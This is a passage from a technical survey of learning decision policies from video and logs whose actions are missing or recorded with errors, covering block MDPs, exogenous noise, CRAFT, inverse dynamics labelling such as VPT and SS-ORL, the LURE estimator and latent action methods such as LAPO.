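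Two actions that have the same effect in a state cannot be told apart there. It doesn't matter which of them the learner takes in that state, but the ambiguity can prevent it from matching actions between the regions on either side.

### Learning states from video

So far we have assumed that the log contains the states themselves. A video contains images instead, so the learner first has to work out which differences between images matter. The standard model for this is the block MDP, which has a small number of hidden states. Each state can produce many different images, but no image can come from two states, so a perfect decoder would map every image to its state. Images of the same state differ only by noise that is drawn afresh at each step.

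*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) examines whether video without actions is enough to learn such a decoder. The learner trains a decoder on video, freezes it, and then learns a task by acting in the environment, where it sees only the decoder's output. The video only has to reveal the states, because the learner finds out what actions do later, by trial and error.

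The analysis covers two training methods. Forward prediction compresses an image into one of $N$ codes and predicts a later image from the code. In temporal contrast, the learner sees two images and classifies the second as coming either a certain number of steps after the first or from a different video.

Both methods work in a block MDP because all images of one hidden state have the same distribution of futures. The particular grain in an image says nothing about what comes next, so a code that keeps only the state predicts as well as the whole image does. This requires that the recorded agent did not react to the noise. It also requires that any two states have different futures in the video. Misra and colleagues call the smallest such difference the margin, $\beta$. With $n$ videos, $S$ hidden states, a horizon of $H$ steps and a frequency of at least $\eta$ for every reachable state,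 forward prediction misreads at most a share

$$\frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F||\Phi|}{\delta}}$$

of the images of any state, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Phi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of decoders and prediction models under consideration. Temporal contrast has the same bound with its own margin, which is never larger and may be much smaller. In return, it only has to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, which usually takes a simpler model than predicting a whole image.

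The margin can be zero even when the best action differs between two states. This happens with the example's state $s$ and a second state in which the effects of L and R are swapped, if the recorded agent chooses between L and R by flipping a coin. The agent then reaches $x$ 55% of the time from either state, so giving the states different codes would not improve forward prediction. If the states are equally common, a learner that sees the same code for both can earn only 0.55 on average, instead of 0.9. If the recorded agent had preferred L in both states, forward prediction would have given them different codes, because $x$ would follow more often from $s$ than from the other state.

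### Exogenous noise

Much of the motion in real video is outside the agent's control and correlated over time. For example, people walk through the background, and their positions in one frame predict their positions in the next. The exogenous block MDP adds a second hidden variable to represent this exogenous noise. The variable changes over time independently of the agent's state and actions, and it does not affect the agent's state or the reward.

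Misra and colleagues prove that it is no longer possible to learn a small, working decoder from video alone. In their construction, an image shows $d$ switches, each on or off with equal probability at the start. The agent controls one switch, which ends up on if the agent's action, 0 or 1, matches the switch's current position. Each of the other switches flips with probability $1/3$, whatever the agent does. The reward is 1 if the controlled switch ends up on, so an agent that can see its switch always succeeds.

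The recorded agent takes action 0 a third of the time, regardless of the state of the switches. Action 0 flips the switch the agent controls, so that switch flips with probability $1/3$, like all the others. The videos have the same distribution whichever switch the agent controls, so no method can identify the controlled switch from them. A decoder that keeps only one switch is useless if the agent controls a different one, and the agent then succeeds half the time.

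The only safe choice is to keep every switch, which takes $2^d$ codes. By the theorem, for any loss $\epsilon$, a decoder with at most $2^{1/(4\epsilon)-1}$ codes loses more than $\epsilon$ in some version of the problem. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the construction has 25 switches, and nearly 17 million codes are not enough, although the agent's own state has only two values.

The theorem holds for any number of videos and later practice runs, so it shows a failure of identification, although Misra and colleagues describe it as an exponential gap in sample complexity. The exponential growth is in the number of codes. The result therefore depends on the decoder being both compact and frozen. A neural network could store 25 switches as 25 separate numbers, and a later learner that examined them one at a time would soon find the right one. The theorem rules this out because each combination of switches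 counts as a separate code, which leaves a simple learner with over 33 million states to explore.

The problem would be easy if actions were recorded, because only the controlled switch always ends up on when the action matches it and off otherwise. Any other switch fits this pattern with probability $5/9$ per step, so after 15 first steps with recorded actions, the chance that any of the 24 others still fits is below 1%.

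### How the methods fail in practice

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions in a small grid world, where the agent has to reach a key, and in two shooting games based on Doom. They added exogenous noise by drawing ten coloured diamonds over the image, each moving along a fixed path. Both forward prediction and temporal contrast led to successful policies without the diamonds, but temporal contrast failed completely once they were added. Forward prediction still worked, but much less well in the grid world, and its performance fell sharply with larger or more numerous diamonds. When the diamonds instead jumped to random positions at every step, forward prediction's performance dropped only slightly, as the theory for block MDPs suggests.

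A small calculation from the same paper explains why contrastive learning fails first. Suppose the agent's state and the noise are one bit each, and both flip at every step of the video. Each image contains $m$ unreliable copies of these bits, $l$ of the noise and $m-l$ of the state. Contrastive learning has to tell real pairs of images from false ones, and tracking either bit is equally useful for this, whatever the value of $l$. Forward prediction has to reproduce the whole image, so it does better by tracking whichever bit has more copies. Its excess loss is $0.69 + 0.19\,l$ if the code keeps the state and $0.69 + 0.19\,(m-l)$ if it keeps the noise. With ten copies, three of them of the noise, these losses are 1.27 and 2.04, so forward prediction keeps the state. When more than half of the copies are of the noise, it keeps the noise instead.

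Learned action codes have the same weakness. Misra and colleagues point out that a code meant to explain the change between two frames may describe the background if the background changes more than the agent does. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) examines when such codes can be identified.

Misra and colleagues also tested ACRO, a method that needs recorded actions, from *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2023). ACRO trains an encoder to predict the agent's action from the current image and a later one. Background movement does not help with this prediction if the recorded agent ignored it, so the encoder can leave it out. ACRO did best in all of their tasks and held up well as they added diamonds. Islam and colleagues also tested it on images that show nine agents side by side, where the recorded actions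 control only one agent, and it again outperformed methods that do not filter out the noise.

### Comparing two agents

Videos of a second agent can replace action labels in the switch problem. If the second agent takes action 0 half the time instead of a third, the switch it controls flips half the time, while the others still flip a third of the time. The switch whose flip rate differs between the two sets of videos is the one the agents control.

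*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called CRAFT. It assumes that every run starts in the same hidden state and that actions have deterministic effects. All the randomness in the controlled state then comes from the agents' choices, so choice can't be confused with chance. In the earlier example, the better action would always lead to $x$ and the worse one never would, so 76% and 41% would be the demonstrators' probabilities of choosing the better action.

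CRAFT works as follows:

1. For each time step, it trains a model on pairs of successive images to estimate the log-odds that a pair came from agent A rather than agent B. With enough data, the estimate depends only on the hidden states before and after the step, because the background behaves the same way for both agents.
2. All runs share a starting state, so the estimates for the first step fall into separate clusters, one for each state that can follow. This sorts the runs by their second state.
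3. Among the runs that share a second state, the estimates for the next step again form clusters, which reveal the third state, and so on.
4. Runs may reach the same state by different routes. CRAFT merges two groups if a classifier cannot tell their images apart.
5. It trains a decoder for each time step on the sorted images.

The models in the first step never use the output of earlier sorting, so errors grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Levine and colleagues show that errors can multiply in a simpler method that retrains on its own sorted data at each step.

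The guarantee needs three conditions on the data. Every possible move between hidden states must make up at least a share $\nu$ of the runs at that time step. Each agent must account for at least a share $\eta$ of the records of every such move. And for any two states that can follow a given state, the odds of going to one rather than the other must differ between the agents by a factor of at least $e^\alpha$. The number of records needed for each move is then, up to logarithmic factors, of order

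$$\frac{H^2\big(\ln(|\Phi|/\delta) + N^2\big)}{\nu\,\eta^2\alpha^4}\,\max\Big(\frac{1}{\nu^2},\,\frac{1}{\epsilon^2\nu'^2}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the largest number of hidden states at any time step, $\nu'$ is the share of runs that pass through the rarest state and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate of the decoder. The complexity of the background does not appear. The difference between the agents matters a great deal, however. If one agent's odds are three times the other's, $\alpha$ is 1.10. If they are only one and a half times as high, $\alpha$ is 0.41 and the bound is about 54 times larger.

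These conditions exclude the demonstrators that Schur's theorem requires for two actions. If one agent always takes L and the other always takes R, each move appears in only one agent's videos, so $\eta$ is 0 and the bound is infinite. Schur's theorem needs these extreme policies to separate the effects of choice from those of chance. CRAFT doesn't need them because it assumes that chance plays no role, but it does need overlap to compare the agents.

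Levine and colleagues tested CRAFT on an artificial problem with 30 steps and images of 128 bits. One bit is the controlled state, which the agent sets directly. Each of the others equals the state when a background bit is 0 and the opposite of the state when it is 1. Agent A acts at random, and agent B leaves the state unchanged three quarters of the time. The table shows how accurately each method's decoder reads the state, averaged over 20 runs.

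| Method | 500 videos per agent | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| The bit that best predicts which agent it is | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| The bits in two successive images that best predict it | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

Choosing a single bit fails because both agents soon spend half their time in each state, so one image hardly distinguishes them. Choosing a pair of bits fails because of a decoy, whose background bit is set at random at the start of each run and never changes. The decoy changes exactly when the true state does, so it identifies the agent equally well, but its value gives no information about the state. CRAFT uses the pairs only to trace each run forward from the common starting state, then looks for the bit that matches the traced state. The test favoured CRAFT because Levine and colleagues gave it the true values of $\nu$,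 $\eta$ and $\alpha$, which nobody would know for real videos.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Misra, Islam, Levine and their colleagues all assume that the recorded agents ignored the exogenous noise. Misra and colleagues defend this by noting that a person playing a game is unlikely to turn left because leaves are moving in the background. The assumption is plausible for leaves, but agents sometimes respond to things they don't control, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian. Islam and colleagues mention that a robot has to take into account people crossing its route. Levine and colleagues suggest that the decoder may benefit from keeping such features, since an expert who responds to them probably has a reason, but their guarantee does not cover that case.

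Comparing agents also requires the background to behave the same way in both sets of videos. If one driver's videos came from a quiet town and the other's from a busy city, the traffic would differ between the datasets, and CRAFT could mistake it for something the drivers control. Schur's exclusion restriction fails in the same situation. The videos alone are not enough to distinguish a difference in the drivers' choices from a difference in their surroundings, so whoever collects the recordings has to ensure that the settings are comparable.

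Levine and colleagues acknowledge that two agents may act the same way in some states. Two competent drivers will both stop at a red light, for example, so comparing them there reveals nothing. They propose recording more agents so that at least some behave differently in each state. They also call the conditions of deterministic effects and a fixed starting state restrictive. A video game that always begins at the same point nearly meets both conditions, but a collection of internet clips meets neither.

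Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* that common robot benchmarks hide the problem because the agent is almost the only thing that moves. In ordinary footage, other people, the camera and the background also move, and Nam and colleagues conclude that observation alone gives no principled way to decide which movement is the action. They therefore train a model to describe all the changes in a scene, then use a small set of trajectories with recorded actions, 32 in most of their experiments, to identify which changes the agent controls.

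## Inferring missing actions from a labelled subset

Nam and colleagues use their 32 trajectories with recorded actions only to find out which changes the agent controls. A learner with more such trajectories can fill in the missing actions directly by training an inverse dynamics model, which predicts an action from the states before and after it. Any method for complete data can then run on the result. Here "labelled" refers to trajectories with recorded actions, not recorded rewards as in reward prediction.

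### Why the answer depends on who was acting

Bayes' rule gives the prediction of an ideal inverse dynamics model. If an agent with policy $\pi$ moved from $s$ to $s'$, the probability that it took action $a$ is

$$p(a \mid s, s') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a')}$$

The probability that an agent took a particular action, given the observed transition, depends on the agent's policy as well as the environment's transition probabilities. In the two-action example, if the agent picks L half the time, the probability that it took L in a run that reached $x$ is $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. If it picks L one time in ten, that probability is only $0.09/0.27 \approx 0.33$. A model trained on the first agent's data therefore mislabels the second agent's actions, however many labels it had.

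The second agent reaches $x$ in 27% of its runs. If the action in each of these runs is labelled by sampling from the first agent's model, 30% of the actions are labelled L, when the true share is 10%. A policy cloned from this data would take L three times as often as the second agent does. The estimated values would be 0.73 for L and 0.07 for R instead of 0.9 and 0.2, although L would still rank first.

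This problem doesn't arise when the transition identifies the action. If L always led to $x$ and R always led to $y$, the model would infer any agent's actions correctly.

The way the learner turns probabilities into labels also matters. If it labels each new run of the first agent with the most likely action, every run to $x$ gets L and every run to $y$ gets R. The share of L is then 55% instead of 50%, which hardly matters for imitation. But L now seems to reach $x$ every time, because the runs in which L led to $y$ are labelled R. A third action that earns 0.95 for certain would look worse than L, although it is better. Drawing labels at random from the predicted probabilities avoids this problem. It assigns L to 82% of the 55% of runs that reached $x$, which gives the correct 45% of all runs.

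A learner could correct for a change of agent. In the labelled runs, L and R lead to $x$ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. If the second agent reaches $x$ 27% of the time and takes L with probability $q$, then $0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.27$, so $q = 0.1$. Using this policy in Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities of the missing actions. The equation is Schur's mixture equation with the actions' effects already known. It has a unique solution only if no action's effects are a linear combination of the others'. The correction also requires both agents to act in the same environment. Ordinary training of an inverse dynamics model does not include it.

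### Why it takes fewer labels than cloning

We could also clone the agent directly from the labelled trajectories. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it is usually better to train an inverse dynamics model on them.

A model that infers an action from the states before and after it often has a simpler function to learn than a policy does. In a maze, a linear classifier can identify the move from the difference between two successive positions, whereas a policy has to encode the route to the exit. The move can also be inferred without knowing the agent's goal. The model's predictions are often more certain, too. An agent crossing an open grid may go right or down with equal success, so its next move is hard to predict, but the change in its position shows which move it made.

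Morin and colleagues also prove that errors in the inverse dynamics model limit the errors of a policy cloned from its labels. Write $h$ for the ideal model, $\hat h$ for the learned one, $\pi$ for the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the clone. With unlimited action-free data,

$$E\big[D(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; E\big[D(h \,\|\, \hat h)\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The clone can be more accurate than the labels because some labelling errors cancel out. When the first agent's model labels the second agent's runs, the two sides are 0.12 and 0.21. This bound is about imitation. It does not protect value estimates, which also depend on whether the right actions go with the right outcomes.

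In Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, cloning from inferred labels far outperformed cloning from the labelled data alone in nine games and gave modest or no gains in the others. The advantage was larger in games without gravity or momentum, where the character moves only when the player moves it. Morin and colleagues drew the labelled and action-free data from the same expert, so they did not test what happens when the two come from different agents.

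### Video PreTraining

In behavioural cloning from observation, an early method from Torabi and colleagues (2018), a clone acts in the environment and records its own actions, which are used to train an inverse dynamics model. The model labels the expert's action-free demonstrations, a better clone learns from those labels, and the cycle repeats. As the clone comes to resemble the expert, its data should become more like the demonstrations the model has to label. But the method needs access to the environment, so it is not offline, and the model cannot learn about situations that the clone never reaches.

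OpenAI removed the cycle and used far more data. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. They also collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, and about 70,000 hours remained after they filtered out other game modes and videos with overlaid logos or faces. They used the model to label the remaining videos with actions, then trained a network with half a billion parameters to imitate the labelled play.

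On held-out recordings from the paid players, the model predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to reach the same accuracy. These figures do not measure the accuracy of the labels on internet videos, since nobody recorded those players' keys. Baker and colleagues note that the paid players may have played differently.

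The imitating network learned to chop trees and turn the wood into planks. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training with online reinforcement learning in the game, it could make diamond tools, which take a skilled person more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

### SS-ORL

Video PreTraining imitates everyone in the videos, good players and bad. If the action-free trajectories include rewards, a learner can try to do better than the people it watches. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories*, study this case with a method called SS-ORL:

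1. Train an inverse dynamics model on the labelled trajectories.
2. Fill in the missing actions with its predictions.
3. Run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm on all the trajectories.

The model predicts a normal distribution over continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, and SS-ORL uses the mean as the missing action. This works when the transition nearly determines the action, but otherwise the mean can be an action the agent never took. For instance, if the agent steered either hard left or hard right, the mean might be straight ahead.

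The model takes as input the states just before and after the action, plus $k$ earlier states. The earlier states help when several agents produced the data, because they help identify which agent was acting. They are useless if all the data came from one agent with a fixed policy that looked only at the current state. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of runs from the two agents in the earlier example, without naming them, and the agent in each run faces the same choice several times. When a choice leads to $x$, the probability that the action was L is 0.66. If the previous choice also led to $x$, the agent is more likely to be the one that favours L, and the probability rises to 0.72. If the previous choice led to $y$, it falls to 0.60.

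Zheng and colleagues argue that states after $s'$ don't help infer the action, because $s$ and $s'$ already contain everything that links the action to the future. Their proof assumes a single policy that depends only on the current state. In the mixed log, the next action would tell us as much about which agent was acting as the previous one did. In their experiments, though, models with extra future states did about as well as models without them.

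Zheng and colleagues tested SS-ORL mainly on the hopper and walker robots. They kept the actions for 10% of the trajectories and deleted them from the rest. To make the task harder, they drew the labelled trajectories from the worst-performing part of the dataset. When the labelled trajectories came only from the worst tenth of the medium-expert walker data, their average return was 0.20, compared with 0.83 for a random sample, where 1 is roughly an expert's score.

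SS-ORL consistently beat training on the labelled trajectories alone. It earned good returns even when the labelled trajectories were poor, and as their quality improved, it caught up with training on the full dataset with all true actions included. The pattern was the same with 1% of the trajectories labelled. SS-ORL caught up more slowly on the medium-replay data, where nearly all trajectories score very low. Of the three offline algorithms tested, TD3BC, which adds a cloning term to Q-learning, lost the least performance when actions were missing.

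The model was trained on poor walkers and had to label good ones, the same change of agent that causes errors in the two-action example. It probably succeeded because these simulators are deterministic and the recorded state includes the speed of every joint, so the transition reveals most of the action. Zheng and colleagues leave open how well their model works in random environments.

They also varied the design and the data:

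- One earlier state ($k = 1$) worked better than none or two. The medium-expert data come from two policies, so this fits the explanation that earlier states help to identify the agent.
- Retraining the model on its own most confident labels made the final policies worse, even where its action predictions were about equally accurate.
- A network that learned actions from the labelled trajectories, and only states and rewards from the others, hardly improved on ignoring the action-free data.
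- Better labelled trajectories helped a great deal, but raising their number from 10% to 50% of the dataset's size made little difference.
- Adding more poor action-free trajectories to good labelled ones harmed the decision transformer, an algorithm that imitates trajectories according to their return. Conservative Q-learning was less sensitive to this.

### Game and robot agents since 2025

Newer systems label videos from many games. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded 335 hours of people playing 31 games, trained one inverse dynamics model across games, and used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video. The model predicted key presses with 61% to 86% accuracy on six games from its training set, and with 48% accuracy on Battlefield 6, which was not in the training set.

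It also overestimated mouse movements in Battlefield 6 by a factor of more than three. The size of a mouse movement can't be inferred from video alone, because a small movement at high sensitivity turns the view as far as a large movement at low sensitivity. A short stretch of recorded play at the start reduced the factor to about 1.1.

The model's accuracy on key presses was 39% with no frames after the action, 49% with 50 milliseconds of future frames, and 73% with 100 milliseconds. This does not contradict the argument from Zheng and colleagues, which assumes complete states. A single frame is not a complete state because it does not show how fast things are moving, and the effect of a key press may take several frames to appear.

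Choi and colleagues then trained robot policies from networks pretrained on this data. The table shows the policies' success rates on simulated arm tasks (LIBERO), simulated navigation (CANVAS) and the task of putting a cube in a box with a real arm.

| Pretraining on games | Arm tasks | Navigation | Real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.8% | 75.3% | 70% |
| Recorded actions, 259 hours | 96.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
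| The same plus 1,055 hours with inferred actions | 92.2% | 83.3% | 80% |

The inferred actions helped navigation and hurt the simulated arm tasks. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise human supervision, while navigation depends more on high-level planning. This explanation is consistent with the inferred labels being roughly right but imprecise. However, the added videos also changed the mix of games, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labelling errors.

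Robotics groups now also label artificial videos with actions. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a system that turns videos of human hands into videos of a robot and infers the robot's actions from them. The system uses an inverse dynamics model only for the finger joints. It calculates the wrist's position from a separate reconstruction of the human hand, because that was more accurate for the wrist than the model.

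A generated video can also show a movement that no action could produce, and an inverse dynamics model will label it anyway. *VeriTouch* (2026) presents a system that screens generated images and touch signals before labelling them, and describes another, TACO, that checks whether the robot could physically make the movement. Such checks catch impossible movements but miss wrong labels that are physically possible. In the two-action example, both L and R could produce a run to $x$, so either label would pass.

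Inferred action labels are probably least accurate where they would be most useful. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that the errors of inverse dynamics models accumulate at the edges of the data distribution. Reward models have the same weakness when the labelled steps miss the important states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) concludes that the model needs enough data with real actions, because several actions may produce similar outcomes.

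### Actions recorded with errors

Sometimes every trajectory has an action column, but the column contains mistakes. A nurse may chart a drug late, or a doctor may order a treatment that the patient never gets. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, show that a log can still identify the value of a target policy when it never shows the true action with certainty. Their main analysis covers two possible actions, and it needs four conditions:

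- Coverage: the log covers the target policy.
- Relevance: in every state, the true action affects the record, the reward and the next state.
- Conditional independence: among cases with the same state and the same true action, the record, the reward and the next state are unrelated to one another.
- Informative record: in every state, the log shows an action more often when the agent took it than when the agent took the other one.

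Suppose the agent takes L half the time and the recorded action is wrong in 20% of cases. L earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and R does so with probability 0.2. The next state is now a separate signal, a test that comes back good after 70% of L actions and 30% of R actions. Treating the recorded actions as correct gives average rewards of 0.76 for L and 0.34 for R. Without the test, perfectly recorded actions with true averages of 0.76 and 0.34 would produce the same log.

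The test separates the two worlds. Let $p$ be the share of L actions, and let $\delta$ be the difference that the true action makes to a signal's average. This is 0.6 for the record, 0.7 for the reward and 0.4 for the test. Since only the action links the signals, the covariance of any two is $p(1-p)$ times the product of their differences. The log shows covariances of 0.105 for record and reward, 0.07 for reward and test, and 0.06 for record and test. Combining them gives

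$$p(1-p)\,\delta_{\text{reward}}^2 = \frac{0.105 \times 0.07}{0.06} = 0.1225$$

The average product of the three signals' deviations from their means is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ times the product of the three differences. This average is zero in this log, so $p$ must be 0.5 and the reward difference is 0.7. The overall average reward is 0.55, so the two actions earn 0.9 and 0.2. Swapping the names of the actions would fit the log equally well, but the fourth condition rules that out.

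### The LURE estimator

Bian and colleagues' estimator, LURE, starts with a guess at the probability that each action was the true one at each step. It then alternates between using these probabilities to fit models of the behaviour policy, the recording errors, the rewards and the transitions, and using the fitted models to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The update uses the formula for an inverse dynamics model, with extra factors for the record and the reward. In the example, when the recorded action is R, the reward is 1 and the test is good, there is a 72% chance that the true action was L, so the record is probably wrong.

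LURE next estimates the target policy's Q-function and corrects the resulting value with the recorded data:

$$\hat V = E\big[V^\pi(s_1)\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_D\Big[\sum_a \omega(s,a)\Big(g'_a\,\big[r - \bar r(s,a)\big] + \gamma\, g_a\,\big[V^\pi(s') - \bar V(s,a)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $E_D$ is the average over the log, and $\omega(s,a)$ is the ratio whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient. The terms $\bar r$ and $\bar V$ are the expected reward and the expected value of the next state. The weights $g_a$ and $g'_a$ replace the unknown action, and they average 1 when the true action is $a$ and 0 otherwise.

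One could compute such a weight from the record alone. For L in the example, it would be $(1 - 0.2)/0.6 \approx 1.33$ when the record shows L and $(0 - 0.2)/0.6 \approx -0.33$ when it shows R. LURE multiplies two factors of this kind. It uses the record and the next state to correct the reward, and the record and the reward to correct the next state's value, so neither correction relies on the signal it is correcting.

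The result is multiply robust, meaning that it approaches the true value if any one of several combinations of models is correct. For example, $\omega$ can be wrong if the models of the record, the rewards and the next state's value are right. This protection may be limited because most of the models depend on the same estimated action probabilities, so errors in those probabilities could make several models wrong at once.

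### Simulations and the sepsis data

Bian and colleagues compared LURE with five methods that treat the record as correct on a three-state problem, a continuous-state problem and CartPole, using 50 trajectories of 50 steps and error rates from 5% to 30%. The other methods were biased, and in the first two problems the bias grew with the error rate. LURE's estimates centred on the true value, and its 95% confidence intervals contained that value 91% to 98% of the time.

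These tests met the conditions by design, with independent noise in the record, the reward and the next state. The CartPole version was also easy in one respect, because Bian and colleagues changed the game so that one of the two actions added 0.8 to every part of the next state, which is sixteen times the standard deviation of the noise.

They then used the MIMIC-III records of 500 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, across 20 decisions about whether to give intravenous fluid. The table shows the estimated discounted total of the organ-failure score, where lower is better, with 95% confidence intervals. The comparison method, double reinforcement learning, assumes the treatment record is correct.

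| Policy | Trusting the record | LURE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Give fluid when the score is 3 or more | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.6) | 65.9 (64.3 to 67.5) |
| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

LURE's estimates clearly favour always giving fluid, while the other method's estimates cannot separate the policies. The true values are unknown, so the table does not show which method is closer. Correcting real recording errors should widen the gap between the policies, as it does in the worked example, but a failure of conditional independence could also widen it. A recovering patient will tend to have both a better organ-failure score and better vital signs, whatever the treatment, and LURE would attribute that correlation to the hidden action. If this raised the covariance of reward and test in the example from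 0.07 to 0.10, with $p$ still estimated at 0.5, the estimated benefit of L over R would be 0.84 instead of 0.7.

Among cases with the same state and action, Wei and colleagues' method for missing rewards works only if the next state is related to the reward, while LURE works only if the two are unrelated. An analyst whose log has both missing rewards and unreliable actions therefore cannot use the next state to repair both.

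A labelled subset would make LURE's most doubtful condition unnecessary. If a hospital checked 500 treatment records against what patients actually received, it could estimate a 20% error rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. In the example, it could then recover the true averages $u$ for L and $v$ for R from the recorded ones by solving $0.8u + 0.2v = 0.76$ and $0.2u + 0.8v = 0.34$, which gives $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.2$. The recording errors would still have to be unrelated to the patient's outcome given the state and true treatment, but the reward and the next state could be related in any way.

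## Latent actions learned from observations alone

The methods in the previous section start from recorded actions, whether accurate or not. Latent action methods first learn a code for whatever changed between two video frames, then learn a policy that outputs these codes, and finally use a few recorded actions to learn how the codes map to real ones. This reduces the number of action labels needed if the codes correspond to the actions.

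### LAPO in three stages

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced latent action policies (LAPO), which work as follows:

1. An encoder takes two successive frames, $s$ and $s'$, and outputs a code $z$. A forward model takes $s$ and $z$ and predicts $s'$. The two networks train together to make the prediction error small.
2. The encoder assigns a code to every step of the video, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame, as in behaviour cloning.
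3. A decoder learns from a small labelled set which real action each code stands for. The policy can then act by passing its codes through the decoder.

The encoder receives the next frame as input, so it could copy that frame into the code. LAPO prevents this with a vector quantisation bottleneck, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries in a limited codebook. The forward model already has $s$, so the code only needs to describe what changed. If the agent's action is the only thing that affects the change, identifying the action is the shortest way to describe it.

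Schmidt and Jiang trained LAPO on about 8 million frames of expert play from the 16 Procgen games. With fewer than 256 labelled steps for the decoder, the policy matched one trained online for 4 million steps, reaching about 44% of the expert's performance. More labels helped only up to a point. Schmidt and Jiang suggest this is because a code can mean different things in different states, which a decoder that receives only the code cannot correct. In BigFish, for example, each real action corresponded to four separate clusters of codes. Delayed effects are another problem, because the code appears when the effect becomes visible, not when the player presses the key.

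Later systems applied the idea at a larger scale. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 11 billion parameters on 30,000 hours of platform-game videos, using only eight possible codes. A user supplies an image and chooses a code at each step, and the model generates the next frame. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning across images, so a user could learn what each one did. *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) presents LAPA, which uses codes to train a robot model that takes images and instructions as input. The model then learns real robot movements from a small labelled set.

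### What a useful code must do

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, by Sébastien Lachapelle, examines when the first stage is certain to recover the actions. It assumes a finite number of actions and a next state that depends only on the current state and the action, $s' = g(s,a)$. A useful code then has three properties:

- **Determinism.** The state and the action together fix the code. This fails if the agent goes left twice from the same state and the encoder outputs code 1 the first time and code 2 the second.
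- **The same meaning in every state.** This fails if code 1 means left and code 2 means right in one state, but the meanings are swapped in another.
- **No merged actions.** This fails if going left and going right both produce code 1.

When all three properties hold, the decoder is a lookup table. Four actions need only four entries, so one correct label for each code the encoder uses is enough. If the codes' meanings varied between regions of the state space, each region would need its own labels, as with Schur's method.

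Good predictions do not guarantee these properties. In the first of Lachapelle's two counterexamples, the code is a copy of the next frame and the forward model returns it unchanged. The prediction is perfect, but going left produces a different code in every state. Limiting the number of codes rules this out.

The second counterexample holds however narrow the bottleneck is. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the forward model can learn to predict what happens next from the state alone, without using the code. The encoder can then output code 1 every time. A driver who always brakes at red lights and accelerates at green ones could produce such data. The policy over codes would learn nothing about driving, so the decoder could not recover the driver's actions from it.

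### The identifiability theorem

Lachapelle's theorem concerns an encoder that gives each code $z$ a probability $q(z \mid s,s')$. With unlimited data, the encoder and the forward model $\hat g$ minimise

$$E\Big[\sum_z q(z\mid s,s')\,\|s'-\hat g(s,z)\|^2 + \beta H\big(q(\cdot\mid s,s')\big)\Big]$$

where $\beta$ is positive and the entropy $H$ is zero only when one code has all the probability. There must be at least as many codes as actions. The encoder's probabilities must vary continuously with the two frames, and the forward model's prediction must vary continuously with the state. The theorem makes four assumptions about the recorded world:

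1. The effect of each action varies continuously with the state.
2. Different actions have different effects in every state.
3. The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region.
4. For any two actions, these regions overlap.

The first two assumptions guarantee determinism. Adding the third gives each code the same meaning everywhere, and adding the fourth prevents merged actions.

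The last two assumptions can be pictured on a map where each point is a state. The blue area covers the states where the demonstrator sometimes goes left, the yellow area covers those where it sometimes goes right, and any overlap is green. Under the third assumption, the blue and yellow areas are each a single connected patch. If the blue area were two islands, going left could have code 1 on one island and code 2 on the other. Under the fourth assumption, the two areas overlap in at least one point. If they were separate, both actions could have code 1, because the location would determine which action the forward model should predict.

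The proof uses the same picture. Under the first two assumptions, some encoder and forward model bring both terms of the objective to zero, so every solution does too. Zero entropy means that each code has probability 0 or 1. The probability of code 1 after going left varies continuously across the blue patch, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1, and going left has the same code throughout the patch. If left and right shared a code, the forward model would receive the same state and code for both actions at a green point, but would have to predict two different outcomes.

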